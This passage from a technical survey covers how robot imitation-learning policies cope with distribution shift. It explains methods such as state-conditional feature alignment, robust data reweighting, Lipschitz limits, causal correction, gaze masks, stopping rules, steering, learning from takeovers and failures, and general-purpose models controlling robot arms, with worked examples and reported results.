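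Lazzati and colleagues measured success, not reaction time, and objects in LIBERO stay still until something touches them. Their results are therefore of little use for estimating how much a slower reaction would reduce success in a busy kitchen. LIBERO-RIG provides some evidence, because most of OpenVLA-OFT's losses at 5 Hz came from moving for too long without new images.

According to the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, lengthening chunks brings little further benefit once they are long enough for deviations to shrink. The shortest chunk with a good success rate is therefore usually the best choice. If a policy predicts 20 actions at a time, an engineer can find this length without retraining by comparing rollouts that execute the first 1, 5, 10 or 20. In some of those rollouts, a person should move the mug while the arm is on its way.

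## Training against changes in sensors and uneven data

Noise injection and corrective labels prepare a policy for the states its own errors lead to, but they don't prepare it for a new lamp or make up for a recorder that dropped most of the frames in which the gripper closed. The training methods for these problems differ mainly in what the engineer has to know in advance. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes methods that use data from the new surroundings from those that use none. Without such data, nobody can guarantee that training covers the surroundings the robot will meet. Image edits are usually made without it. The methods below need more specific knowledge.

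| What the engineer has | Training method | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment images with measured task states | Align features state by state | Simulated driving |
| Deployment demonstrations with actions | Align features and actions together | Real robot arms |
| A limit on how uneven the demonstrations are | Worst-case weighting | Simulated walking and a grid maze |
| A limit on the size of sensor noise | Lipschitz regularisation | Simulated balancing and walking |
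| A hidden cause with a noisy measurement | Causal correction | Simulated and hospital data |
| A record of where the expert looked | Gaze regularisation | Atari games and simulated driving |

### Aligning the features of two rooms

Suppose the engineer recorded the mug demonstrations in a laboratory and has a few hundred images from the kitchen where the robot will work. One approach is to train the image encoder until its features have the same distribution for images from both rooms, so that the rest of the policy receives familiar inputs in the kitchen.

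Matching feature distributions can match the wrong situations. Suppose the mug is on the left in 70% of the laboratory images but only 30% of the kitchen images, and the encoder produces either "left" or "right" features. A perfect match then requires "left" features for 70% of the kitchen images, including some where the mug is on the right.

| Encoder | Kitchen images with "left" features | Kitchen images with the wrong features |
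|---|---|---|
| Correct for every image | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong for some images with the mug on the right | 70% | 40% |
| Left and right swapped | 70% | 100% |

Only the two faulty encoders match the laboratory. The remedy is to compare images of the same task state, so that kitchen images with the mug on the left have to match laboratory images with the mug on the left. Liu and Cao call their version State-Conditional Adversarial Learning (SCAL). They prove that the policy's imitation error is the same in both rooms if the physics, the starting states, and the distribution of the features l for every state s are the same.

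SCAL measures misalignment with a discriminator, a network that receives a pair (l, s) and estimates the probability Q that it came from the laboratory. The swapped encoder produces "left" features together with a mug on the right, a pair that never occurs in the laboratory, so the discriminator can detect the fault. But Q also reflects how often each state occurs. For a mug on the left, even a correct encoder gives Q/(1 − Q) = 0.7/0.3. SCAL therefore computes

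log [Q/(1 − Q) × p_kitchen(s)/p_lab(s)],

which here is log 1 = 0, and averages it over the laboratory data. The encoder learns to reduce this average along with the behaviour cloning loss. The correction for state frequencies is a constant as far as the encoder is concerned, so it improves the measurement of misalignment without changing the direction of training.

For imperfect alignment, Liu and Cao prove that

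J_kitchen ≤ J_lab + M√[(2γ/(1 − γ))(D + σ)].

Here J is the imitation error, M its largest possible value, D the misalignment of the features, σ the difference between the raw images and γ a discount factor just below 1. The σ term is a weakness because σ is infinite if the two rooms never produce the same image. Liu and Cao argue that normalising the images keeps σ small, but they assume that images are noisy linear functions of the state. Since the policy acts only on the features, applying the same proof to features instead of images would remove σ and leave M√[2D/(1 − γ)]. With γ = 0.99, D must still be below 0.00005 to keep the bound on the added error below 10% of M. The bound gives a reason to align features but is too loose to certify a policy.

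In their racing simulator, Liu and Cao collected between 128 and 2,048 images from a track with a new appearance, distributed along the track in three ways, and used SCAL to train five policies for each combination of image count and distribution. These policies drove about as far or farther without a collision than policies trained by DAgger on the new track, and performance remained strong with 256 images. The comparison favours SCAL somewhat, because it also had an expert's labels on the original track. In another test, a slow, cautious controller collected the new images, yet the policy learned to race at high speed on both tracks.

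An engineer could supply the task states that SCAL needs by photographing the mug and gripper at measured positions in the kitchen, without demonstrating the task. Liu and Cao did not test SCAL on a real robot, and they warn that its learning rates need careful tuning for each problem.

When the states can't be measured, recorded actions can partly replace them, because an operator who reaches left usually does so for a mug on the left. *EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses actions in this way to align recordings of people at work with robot demonstrations. It relies on optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of samples so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and it measures mismatch in both features and actions. In three real manipulation tasks, success was 44 percentage points higher than with other methods that also learned from human data. *Generalizable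 Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) applies the same idea to many simulated demonstrations and a few real ones. Both methods need some demonstrations with actions for the target robot, so kitchen images alone would not be enough.

### Weighting uneven demonstrations

Demonstrations can also contain the right actions but the wrong proportions of states. Suppose the operator spends 60 steps approaching the mug, 20 grasping it and 20 placing it, but the recorder keeps only one in five of the grasping frames. Grasping then makes up about 5% of the data instead of 20%. If the network cannot fit all the data, errors in the grasp will add little to its training loss.

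An engineer who knew the true proportions could correct this by giving each grasping frame a weight of 4.2 and every other frame 0.84. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address the case where the true proportions are unknown. Their method, DrilDICE, first appeared at a conference in 2024. It trains the policy for the least favourable proportions d that are still plausible:

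min_π max_d E_{s∼d}[C_π(s)] − α D_f(d ‖ d_data).

C_π(s) is the policy's error in state s, D_f measures how far d departs from the proportions in the data, and α sets the penalty for departing. A search limited only by this penalty could put far too much weight on a few states where the policy does badly. DrilDICE therefore also requires d to satisfy a flow constraint:

d(s) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s̄, ā) d(s̄, ā).

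The time spent in a state must equal the contribution from episodes that start there, ρ(s), plus that from earlier states s̄ and actions ā that lead there with probability P. This constraint rules out, for example, a robot that spends half its time grasping the mug but never approaches it. To apply it, DrilDICE needs the next state for every recorded step.

A learned function ν enforces the constraint approximately. For a step from s to s′, the method computes

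e = C_π(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s),

w = max(0, 1 + artanh(2e/α)),

and multiplies that step's behaviour cloning loss by w. A step with e = 0 keeps a weight of 1, one with e = 0.4α gets about 2.1, and one with e = −0.4α drops out.

If the data were complete and the expert always took the same action in a given state, the flow constraint alone would determine the weights. Each state would have only one recorded action, and only the expert's own proportions would be consistent with those actions, the physics and the starting states. The worst-case search matters when limited data or a simple ν leaves the constraint only partly enforced.

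Results from a small four-room maze fit this reading. Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. In the worst quarter of episodes, ordinary cloning scored 55 on a scale where the expert scores 100, and DrilDICE scored 80. Choosing the *most* favourable proportions under the same constraint gave 77, so the constraint probably accounted for most of the improvement.

The worst-case search made a much larger difference in simulated walking and running. The table shows the published scores for each task, averaged over six unevenly sampled datasets.

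| Training weights | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 26 | 24 | 36 |
| Worst case, no flow constraint | 31 | 34 | 24 |
| Best case, with flow constraint | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| DrilDICE | 56 | 69 | 46 |

DrilDICE had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets, but its advantage depended on the choice of the measure D_f. With another common measure, its average fell from 69 to 40 on the walker and from 46 to 31 on the half-cheetah, which is below ordinary cloning. Weighting also cannot replace missing examples. When most of the half-cheetah data came from late in each run, DrilDICE scored 5.7 and ordinary cloning 2.4.

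Seo and colleagues gave the policies the exact state rather than images and did not use real robots. They assume that every recorded action is correct and that the physics does not change. DrilDICE therefore addresses a faulty recorder or a biased choice of clips, but it does not prepare a policy for a new camera.

### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

If an engineer knows only that sensor noise will stay below a certain size, one option is to limit how much the policy's action can change with its input. A policy is L-Lipschitz if, for any two observations,

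‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ L‖o − o′‖.

Noise of size δ can then change the action by at most Lδ. With L = 2, a 3 mm error in the mug's reported position changes the commanded movement by at most 6 mm.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, L, through the network's weights. Each layer can enlarge a change in its input by at most a factor set by its weights, and the product of these factors is an upper bound on L for the whole network. Training adds a penalty whenever the product exceeds a chosen value. The true L may be much smaller than the product, so the penalty can restrict the policy more than necessary.

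Wu and colleagues also bound the effect on reward. For a stochastic policy, the loss is at most R_max Lδ/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step and L refers to changes in the action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires Lδ ≤ 0.001, a very strict condition. The proof for deterministic policies also requires smooth physics, as does the guarantee for noise injection.

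In simulation, the method helped most against noise that another network had learned to make as harmful as possible.

| Average reward, ordinary cloning → with a limit on L | No noise | Random noise | Most harmful noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 → 3,330 | 2,087 → 2,647 | 889 → 1,094 |
| Walker | 4,378 → 4,370 | 4,370 → 4,368 | 1,394 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 → 5,313 | 5,244 → 5,313 | 2,348 → 3,548 |

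Random noise hardly affected ordinary cloning on the walker and the humanoid, so there was little room for improvement. A worn sensor's errors are more likely to resemble random noise than deliberately harmful noise. The best L varied from 5 for the humanoid to 50 for the hopper. Setting L too small makes the policy worse even without noise, and setting it too large has no effect. The policies received a short list of state readings, and Wu and colleagues did not test image inputs or real robots.

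Moving the camera changes the image too much for this guarantee to help. A colour image of 320 by 240 pixels has 230,400 values, each between 0 and 1. If moving the mug by 5 cm changes 4% of these values by 0.3 each, the distance between the images before and after the move is 0.3 × √9,216, or about 29. The policy has to move the gripper 5 cm farther for the second image, so L must be at least 5/29, or about 0.17 cm per unit of distance.

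| Change to the image | Distance between images | Largest change in action that L = 0.17 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 in every value | 4.8 | 0.8 cm |
| Mug moved by 5 cm | 29 | 5 cm |
| Camera bumped, changing 10% of values by 0.3 | 46 | 7.9 cm |

The guarantee is useful for the noise, but after the bump it allows an error larger than the mug's movement. A smaller L would not solve this, because the policy could no longer respond correctly when the mug moved. Any change that alters the image more than an important movement does causes the same problem.

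### Correcting for a hidden cause

Sometimes the engineer knows the likely cause of the change but not how large it will be. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers an expert who responds to something the recordings contain only as a noisy measurement. In one example, a driver senses how slippery the road is, but the recordings contain only a wheel-slip reading.

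Ordinary cloning has two options here, and either can fail. If it uses the slip reading, a car with a differently calibrated sensor will mislead the policy. If it leaves the reading out, it can still learn that slow cars are usually on ice, because drivers slow down there, and that link may not hold elsewhere. Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, instead looks for the action the expert would choose most often if somebody set the car's state to s regardless of the road:

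P(A⁽ˢ⁾ = a) = Σ_u P(expert chooses a | s, u) P(u),

where u is the hidden grip. This quantity depends on how common each level of grip is, but not on the sensor or on how grip and speed go together.

Nobody recorded u, so CausIL uses the car's previous state and the slip reading as two indirect signs of it. Suppose the driver brakes at state s if the road is icy and waits if it is dry.

| | Previously fast | Previously slow | All records |
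|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports no slip | 76% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver waits at state s | 80% | 40% | To be found |

The first two columns describe records in which the car is now in state s. A mix of 75% fast and 25% slow reproduces the overall sensor figure, since 0.75 × 76 + 0.25 × 48 = 69. The same mix therefore has the overall share of dry roads, and applying it to the driver's actions gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. CausIL waits. The calculation never needed the sensor's error rate. With more possible values, it becomes a matrix equation,

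P(A⁽ˢ⁾) = P(A | Z, s) P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ P(W),

where Z is the previous state and W the measurement. For continuous values, CausIL estimates a function that plays the same role.

The method recovers the right answer only under certain conditions:

1. Given the current state and the grip, the previous state has no further effect on the expert's action.
2. Given the grip, the slip reading does not depend on the car's current or previous state.
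3. Every state of the car can occur at every level of grip.
4. Once the grip is known, the state the car happens to be in gives no further information about how the expert would act if somebody set the state to s.
5. The previous state and the slip reading carry enough information to tell the levels of grip apart.

In the example, the fifth condition would fail if the sensor reported no slip equally often after fast and slow driving, because every mix of the two would then fit the readings. The second condition is doubtful for a real car, whose wheels may slip more at high speed.

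CausIL is also somewhat less accurate when nothing changes. If 90% of the records at state s came from previously slow cars, the driver waited in only 44% of them. Ordinary cloning would brake at s and match the driver 56% of the time, whereas CausIL would wait and match 44% of the time. CausIL ignores the slip sensor during deployment, so it would wait at s even on ice. CausIL makes most sense when the engineer has good reason to expect the sensor or the old correlations to change.

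Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on simulated data and on real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions. When they reversed the relationship between the measurement and the hidden variable, cloning that used the measurement performed much worse, while CausIL stayed stable. CausIL also had lower error on a group of sicker patients. The theory doesn't fully explain that second result, because selecting sicker patients changes P(u). The experiments covered only choices among a few actions, and none involved a robot.

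### Recording where the expert looks

An expert's gaze can identify the relevant part of a scene without a causal model or data from deployment. In the two-by-two example, if an eye tracker records the operator looking at the mug, training can favour the mug rule over the background rule without new demonstrations.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn the gaze recordings into a mask g for each image, which is bright where the expert looked. The mask also includes fainter spots from the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at an object before they need it. The training loss is

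L = L_BC + λ‖φ(o) − g‖²,

where φ(o) is a map of how strongly the image encoder's last layer responds at each location. The second term encourages strong responses where the expert looked and weak ones elsewhere. The policy needs no eye tracker during deployment.

The method assumes that experts do not look at irrelevant features, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts can get distracted. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. The gaze loss improved average scores over ordinary cloning by 13.0% in the normal games and by 27.1% when the screen also showed the previous action, the misleading cue that de Haan and colleagues had used. OREO, which hides random objects during training and needs no gaze data, improved scores by 13.0% and 11.3% in the same two settings, so the gaze loss had an advantage only when the misleading cue was present.

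Gaze training did not remove the shortcut's effect, however. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the previous action on screen scored lower than ordinary cloning without the action on screen. An engineer who can identify a misleading cue and crop it out should do that first.

In simulated driving, the method improved on ordinary cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. These figures are uncertain because each method had only one trained policy and each test had 40 routes. In two Atari games, the method still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the demonstrations had gaze data, which would reduce the cost of recording it.

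Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test the method on real robots, and they note that gaze is harder to record when the expert moves around in an open space. The method also doesn't address the copycat problem, because a gaze mask shows which part of the image matters but not whether the policy is repeating its last action. Even with the mask, the mug may look different under a new lamp than it did in the training images.

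## Detecting and correcting shift during deployment

Most of the remedies described so far change the policy before deployment, so somebody has to anticipate the shift. A robot can also respond to a shift as it happens. The most cautious response is to stop and hand control to a person. If the deviation is small, software may be able to steer the arm back to states that the policy can handle. If the same failure keeps happening, the robot can learn from an operator's corrections or from its own failed attempts.

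### Stopping before an unsupported action

To stop in time, a robot needs to test whether its demonstrations still determine the right action. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) bases such a test on disagreement between policies. In the earlier two-by-two example, the mug rule and the background rule both reproduce every demonstration. Suppose the robot follows the mug rule and finds the mug on the right against background A. Under the background rule, it would reach the other way. The robot stops because the demonstrations do not determine which rule is correct.

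Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when policies are deterministic:

1. Find the policies in the class that reproduce every recorded action, and choose one to control the robot.
2. Choose a few of the others as validators, using recordings of an expert in the new environment. These recordings show the states but not the actions.
3. At every step, compare the validators' actions with the chosen policy's, and stop at the first disagreement.

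If every remaining policy served as a validator, the robot would stop at almost any state missing from the demonstrations, even in the original environment. The recordings from the new environment help select a few validators that detect nearly all the disagreements that matter there.

The guarantee has two parts. In the original environment, the robot rarely stops. In the new one, its cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's. The physics and the starting states may differ in any way between the two environments. With n recordings from each, the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a fraction of the largest possible cost) are both at most

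6√(6k ln|Π| / n), where k = log₂(5/δ), rounded up.

As before, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million policies and δ = 5%, keeping both figures below 10% requires about 2.1 million recordings from each environment. The formula shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it does not give a useful estimate of how many recordings a real robot needs.

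Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in which an expert took over after each stop. They trained each policy on 30 demonstrations and set a threshold meant to stop no more than 5% of episodes in the original environment.

| Task and change | Episodes stopped in the original environment | Share of the gap to the expert closed in the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
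| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% strength | 1.6% | 51% |

Handing over to the expert at the first step would close the whole gap, so these figures are evidence that the expert took over in time, not that the robot did the task alone. In four of the five tasks, simply stopping when enough candidate policies disagreed worked about as well. But the candidates have to differ. On the walker, near-copies of the original policy closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with it on the new recordings closed 51%.

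The robot has to stop while the expert can still recover. After a single shove to the walker, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked familiar. The method also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot stops in the new environment, so after a large shift it may stop in nearly every episode.

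### Steering back towards the demonstrations

When nobody is available to take over, the robot has to correct itself. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, do this by separating two kinds of learning. Imitating clumsy rollouts makes a policy clumsy, but the same rollouts are useful for learning what each action does. The method has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion policy on clean expert demonstrations only.
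2. Run versions of the policy saved during training, and record what happens, whether or not they succeed.
3. Train a dynamics model on the demonstrations and rollouts together. Given the current image features and a candidate action chunk, it predicts the image features that will follow.
4. During deployment, measure how far the current features are from the nearest demonstration. If they are too far away, adjust the action chunk so that the predicted features come closer.

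If z is the current feature vector and z_j are those of the demonstrations, the distance is

δ(z) = min_j ‖z − z_j‖².

Suppose the gripper has drifted 2 cm to the left of every recorded approach to the mug. The dynamics model predicts that moving straight ahead would keep it off course, while moving right would produce a view like those in the demonstrations. The adjustment therefore turns the planned movement to the right, although no operator demonstrated that correction. The adjustment applies only to the diffusion policy's last few noise-removal steps, when the action chunk is already mostly formed.

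The table gives success rates in simulation. The first four tasks used a fifth of the available demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitating all rollouts too | Imitating successful rollouts too | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Hanging a tool | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
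| LIBERO-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Imitating all the rollouts lowered success in every task, which supports keeping them out of the policy's training data. An image-based version of CCIL, the corrective-label method described earlier, did well on the square-nut task but roughly halved success on the tool-hanging task. Latent Policy Barrier's advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

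On a real robot, the success rate for threading a belt around two pulleys was 55% without steering and 75% with it, over 40 rollouts per method, a difference that chance could explain. In another test, the wrist camera started facing away from the cup and saucer. The original policy kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With steering, the arm tilted the camera down until the objects came into view.

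The method corrects only short, local deviations. It requires the original demonstrations and a new dynamics model for each task. Collecting rollouts from half-trained policies also poses some of the same risk to equipment as DAgger, although nobody has to label the results.

### When familiar is the wrong target

Steering towards familiar observations assumes that the robot's movements caused the unfamiliarity. If somebody has changed the lamp, every image may be far from the demonstrations, and moving the gripper will not change that. The correction could then pull the arm towards a position where the lighting looks more familiar, even if the mug is elsewhere.

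A robot can stay in states that match the demonstrations without making progress on the task, for example by leaving its gripper at the starting position. It may also need to pass through states that no demonstration contains, for example to pick up a fallen mug.

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, therefore combine familiarity with task success. A detector trained on the demonstrations gives each new state an anomaly score U, which is high for unfamiliar states. The reward for each step is

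r = −(log U − μ)/σ + r_task,

where μ and σ are the usual mean and spread of log U, and r_task is the standardised reward for success. A value function learns to predict the total of these rewards over the future, and its gradient steers the policy's actions. The robot can therefore accept a brief unfamiliar state if it is likely to lead to success.

On four simulated tasks with a robot hand, GUARD averaged 96.0% success under normal conditions and 80.0% with disturbed dynamics. The best alternative was 21 and 20 percentage points lower, respectively. The alternatives included Latent Policy Barrier and a value function trained on task success alone, so combining the two signals worked better than using either one separately. GUARD needed 800 initial episodes and another 3,600 during online training for each task, along with a signal for success. The disturbances affected the dynamics rather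 than the camera, so the results do not show whether GUARD can handle the new lamp.

### Acting on predicted observations

Some disturbances make the camera's current view a poor basis for action. In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the policy act on predicted observations for a while instead. Their Dream Diffusion Policy trains a policy and a world model with a shared encoder. The world model predicts future observations, and during deployment the system compares each prediction with the encoded observation. A large difference indicates that something unexpected has happened.

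If somebody moves the mug 10 cm to the right while the gripper is approaching, the robot waits until the mug is still, and a separate pose estimator measures how far it has moved. The robot shifts its gripper by the same 10 cm and continues as if the mug were in its old place. The policy receives predicted features, and each new action chunk helps to predict the next features. Once the grasp is finished, the robot reverses the shift and checks whether the real and predicted observations agree again.

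When objects were displaced in simulation, the method succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, compared with 23.9% for a version that tracked the objects but did not use predicted observations. On a real arm, the corresponding rates were 83.3% and 3.3%. The real robot still succeeded in 76.7% of attempts when it used no camera images after the first observation, which suggests that the tasks needed little visual feedback once the robot had located the objects.

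Latent Policy Barrier is meant to make the real observation familiar to the policy, while Hu and colleagues temporarily replace it. Replacing the observation suits cases where an object has moved or the view is blocked, but it leaves the policy unable to react if the mug slips during the grasp. The replacement method also assumes that displaced objects come to rest. It needs an accurate pose estimator, which also depends on a camera, and engineers have to specify when each part of the task is complete.

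### Learning from an operator's takeovers

If a policy repeatedly misses a socket by a few millimetres, an operator can show it the right movement at the moment it fails. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the original policy unchanged and train a small correction module beside it. The robot executes

action = b + Δ,

where b is the original policy's action and Δ the module's correction. When the operator takes over and chooses action h, the obvious training target for Δ is h − b.

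It may seem natural to give the module b as an input, so that it knows what to correct. The paper proves that this defeats the purpose. Let x be the module's other inputs, such as the images and the arm's readings. Its error on one example is then

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h.

The expression in brackets, f(b, x), is the robot's whole action. Every f corresponds to exactly one correction, Δ = f − b, and both give the same error on every example. Finding the best correction is therefore the same problem as finding the best complete policy by behaviour cloning. This holds for any number of takeovers and any loss that depends on this error. The small module has to relearn the operator's whole action from images, in the situations where a much larger policy failed.

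The proof assumes that the module can represent any function of its inputs, but such a module could work out a deterministic policy's action from the same images, so withholding b might not help. In practice a small module can't do this, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof for leaving b out. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the original policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Success rose to 95.0% with the correction module but fell to 40.0% when the module also received b. In many of those failures, the gripper moved back and forth above the target until time ran out.

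The module receives the length of the original policy's step because operators slow down near a target, and copying them directly would train the module to slow the robot down. If the policy would move 5 mm per step and the operator moves 1 mm, the training target is the point 5 mm further along the operator's path. Without this adjustment, success on the pad task was 77.5%.

Training continues while the operator works. A quarter of each batch of takeover examples comes from the latest takeover, so each new correction takes effect quickly. A penalty keeps Δ close to zero in states where nobody has intervened.

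The real-world test was inserting three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten trials per plug. The original π0.5 policy had learned from five hours of demonstrations. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over, retrained π0.5 on the same two hours of takeovers. HIL-SERL used reinforcement learning on the robot after two hours of separate demonstrations.

| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Average |
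|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 with HG-DAgger | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| π0.5 with the correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

The difference between 53.3% and 20.0% is unlikely to be chance, and it shows that how a policy uses takeovers matters. Takeovers are still human data, but the operator provides them where the policy fails instead of repeating what it already does well. The study did not compare them with two more hours of ordinary demonstrations, so it did not measure the benefit of choosing those moments. Almost half of the insertions still failed after the corrections.

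### Learning from failed attempts

A robot can also learn without an operator's corrections if somebody records whether each attempt succeeded. Behaviour cloning can't use a failed attempt, because the policy would learn to repeat it. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses failures to train a value function Q, which estimates how likely an action chunk is to lead to success, and how soon.

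Their method, Q-Planning, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes N action chunks a₁, …, a_N, and the robot executes their weighted average:

a = Σ w_i a_i, with w_i proportional to exp(Q(o, a_i)/λ).

A successful attempt receives a reward of 1 at the end, discounted by 1% per step. A success 100 steps away is worth 0.37, and one 200 steps away is worth 0.13. A failed attempt gets no reward, which lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it.

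On a real two-armed robot, each policy started with 100 demonstrations and then made five rounds of 20 attempts.

| Task | Original policy | Value function from demonstrations only | After five rounds | Imitating successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The first improvement may come partly from averaging the proposals. The published settings keep Q between 0 and 1 and set λ to 1, so the best proposal can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. Comparing the results with a plain average would show how much the value function contributes at that stage. The later improvement probably came from the updated value function, since the policy did not change.

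When learning from failure, the value function can only favour movements that the policy proposes, so it cannot help if the policy never proposes one that could pick up a fallen mug. The method therefore suits a policy that already succeeds sometimes, but not often enough. Giridhar and colleagues also relied on a person to judge each real attempt.

### General-purpose models in control

Another approach avoids training a robot policy. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026) connected general-purpose AI models to robots through a program called AMP1. The model receives camera images, writes and runs code, commands the arm and revises its plan after seeing the result. It needs no demonstrations of the task, so there are none for the deployment scene to differ from.

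With Claude Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world attempts at 12 tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 30, and FLUX 3 Action, a robot policy that also predicts future images, succeeded in 49. AMP1 had the advantage of being able to reset the arm after a collision, whereas the other policies' attempts ended if a collision stopped the arm. Without resets, AMP1 still succeeded 94 times.

The model could also correct some sensing faults. When the gripper missed its target, the model compared the gripper's position in the images with the commanded position, then adjusted the camera calibration for the rest of the episode. In simulation, removing both depth images and calibration lowered the model's success rate from 82.8% to 75.8%. The success rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 51.6% to 10.7%, so this robustness depends heavily on the model.

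Shift can still degrade the performance of general-purpose models, however. *MotorMind* (2026), another program for controlling robots with such models, succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on the basic LIBERO-PRO tasks and 53.8% on altered versions of them.

Models such as GPT-6 Astra can use corrections without retraining. Guo and colleagues let an operator take over from the model, then added the arm's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the next prompt. On one LIBERO-Plus task, putting a mug in a microwave with changed cameras and starting poses, the success rate rose from an already high 94.8% to 99.6%. On a task in another simulator, attaching a camera to a tripod, it rose from 0% to 50%.

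Demonstrations can help in the same way, depending on their form. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra an expert's attempt at the same LIBERO-Plus task in a differently altered scene, and varied how they presented it. Over 50 attempts per condition, the model succeeded 64% of the time with either no demonstration or video frames alone, 78% with written steps, and 86% with video, written steps and recorded movements together.

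Smaller tests on real robots support the same conclusion. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Policy, a program that lets GPT-6 Astra control a robot. GPT-Policy's success at unscrewing a bottle cap rose from 0 of 3 attempts to 2 of 3 with a robot video, and to 3 of 3 with the video and recorded actions. For removing and reinserting a plug, the paper reports both 2 of 3 and 0 of 3 successes with video and actions, so that result is unusable.

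AMP1 can also keep notes and code from its own attempts. On 42 simulated two-handed tasks, up to 48 practice attempts per task raised success on new layouts from 26.4% to 84.1%. In one task, the robot had to stand a mahjong tile the right way up, but the instruction left out the orientation. The model found this rule by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. The 84.1% is somewhat optimistic, because Bagherieh and colleagues repeated the practice run five times for each task and evaluated the most successful run. Unlike Q-Planning, this method can introduce a strategy that the robot had not tried before.

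### Speed and fine contact

The main drawback of a general-purpose model is that it is slow. AMP1's successful real-world attempts took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of reasoning. π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action averaged 62 and 44 seconds, although they succeeded on fewer and generally easier tasks. In one towel task, GPT-Policy took about 15 seconds per decision, long enough for a mug sliding at 10 cm per second to move 1.5 metres.

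Practice can reduce the delay. After two rounds of practice, AMP1 could usually reuse saved code, which halved the number of calls to the model. Q-Planning is much faster because its policy and value function are smaller. On simulated two-armed tasks, it chose an action chunk in 0.4 seconds, well before the previous chunk ran out.

Errors during fine contact are harder to correct, because a few correct target positions do not specify how to respond as a plug meets the edge of its socket. Guo and colleagues state that adding takeovers to the prompt cannot provide the continuous, rapid corrections that such movements need. On a benchmark that required precise alignment and coordinated turning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without demonstrations. In real-world tests by Zhou and colleagues, it succeeded in 40% of attempts overall but failed every attempt at some of the constrained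 tasks. AMP1 had a much higher real-world success rate, but its 12 tasks involved grasping, pouring, pushing and stacking, with no tight insertion.

Touch sensors can supply some of the information that camera images lack. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on five simulated contact tasks. It succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when it received the measured forces as text. The researchers also saw repeated collisions between the robot's two arms. They recommend a separate safety layer that checks both arms' planned paths and can interrupt a movement without waiting for the model.
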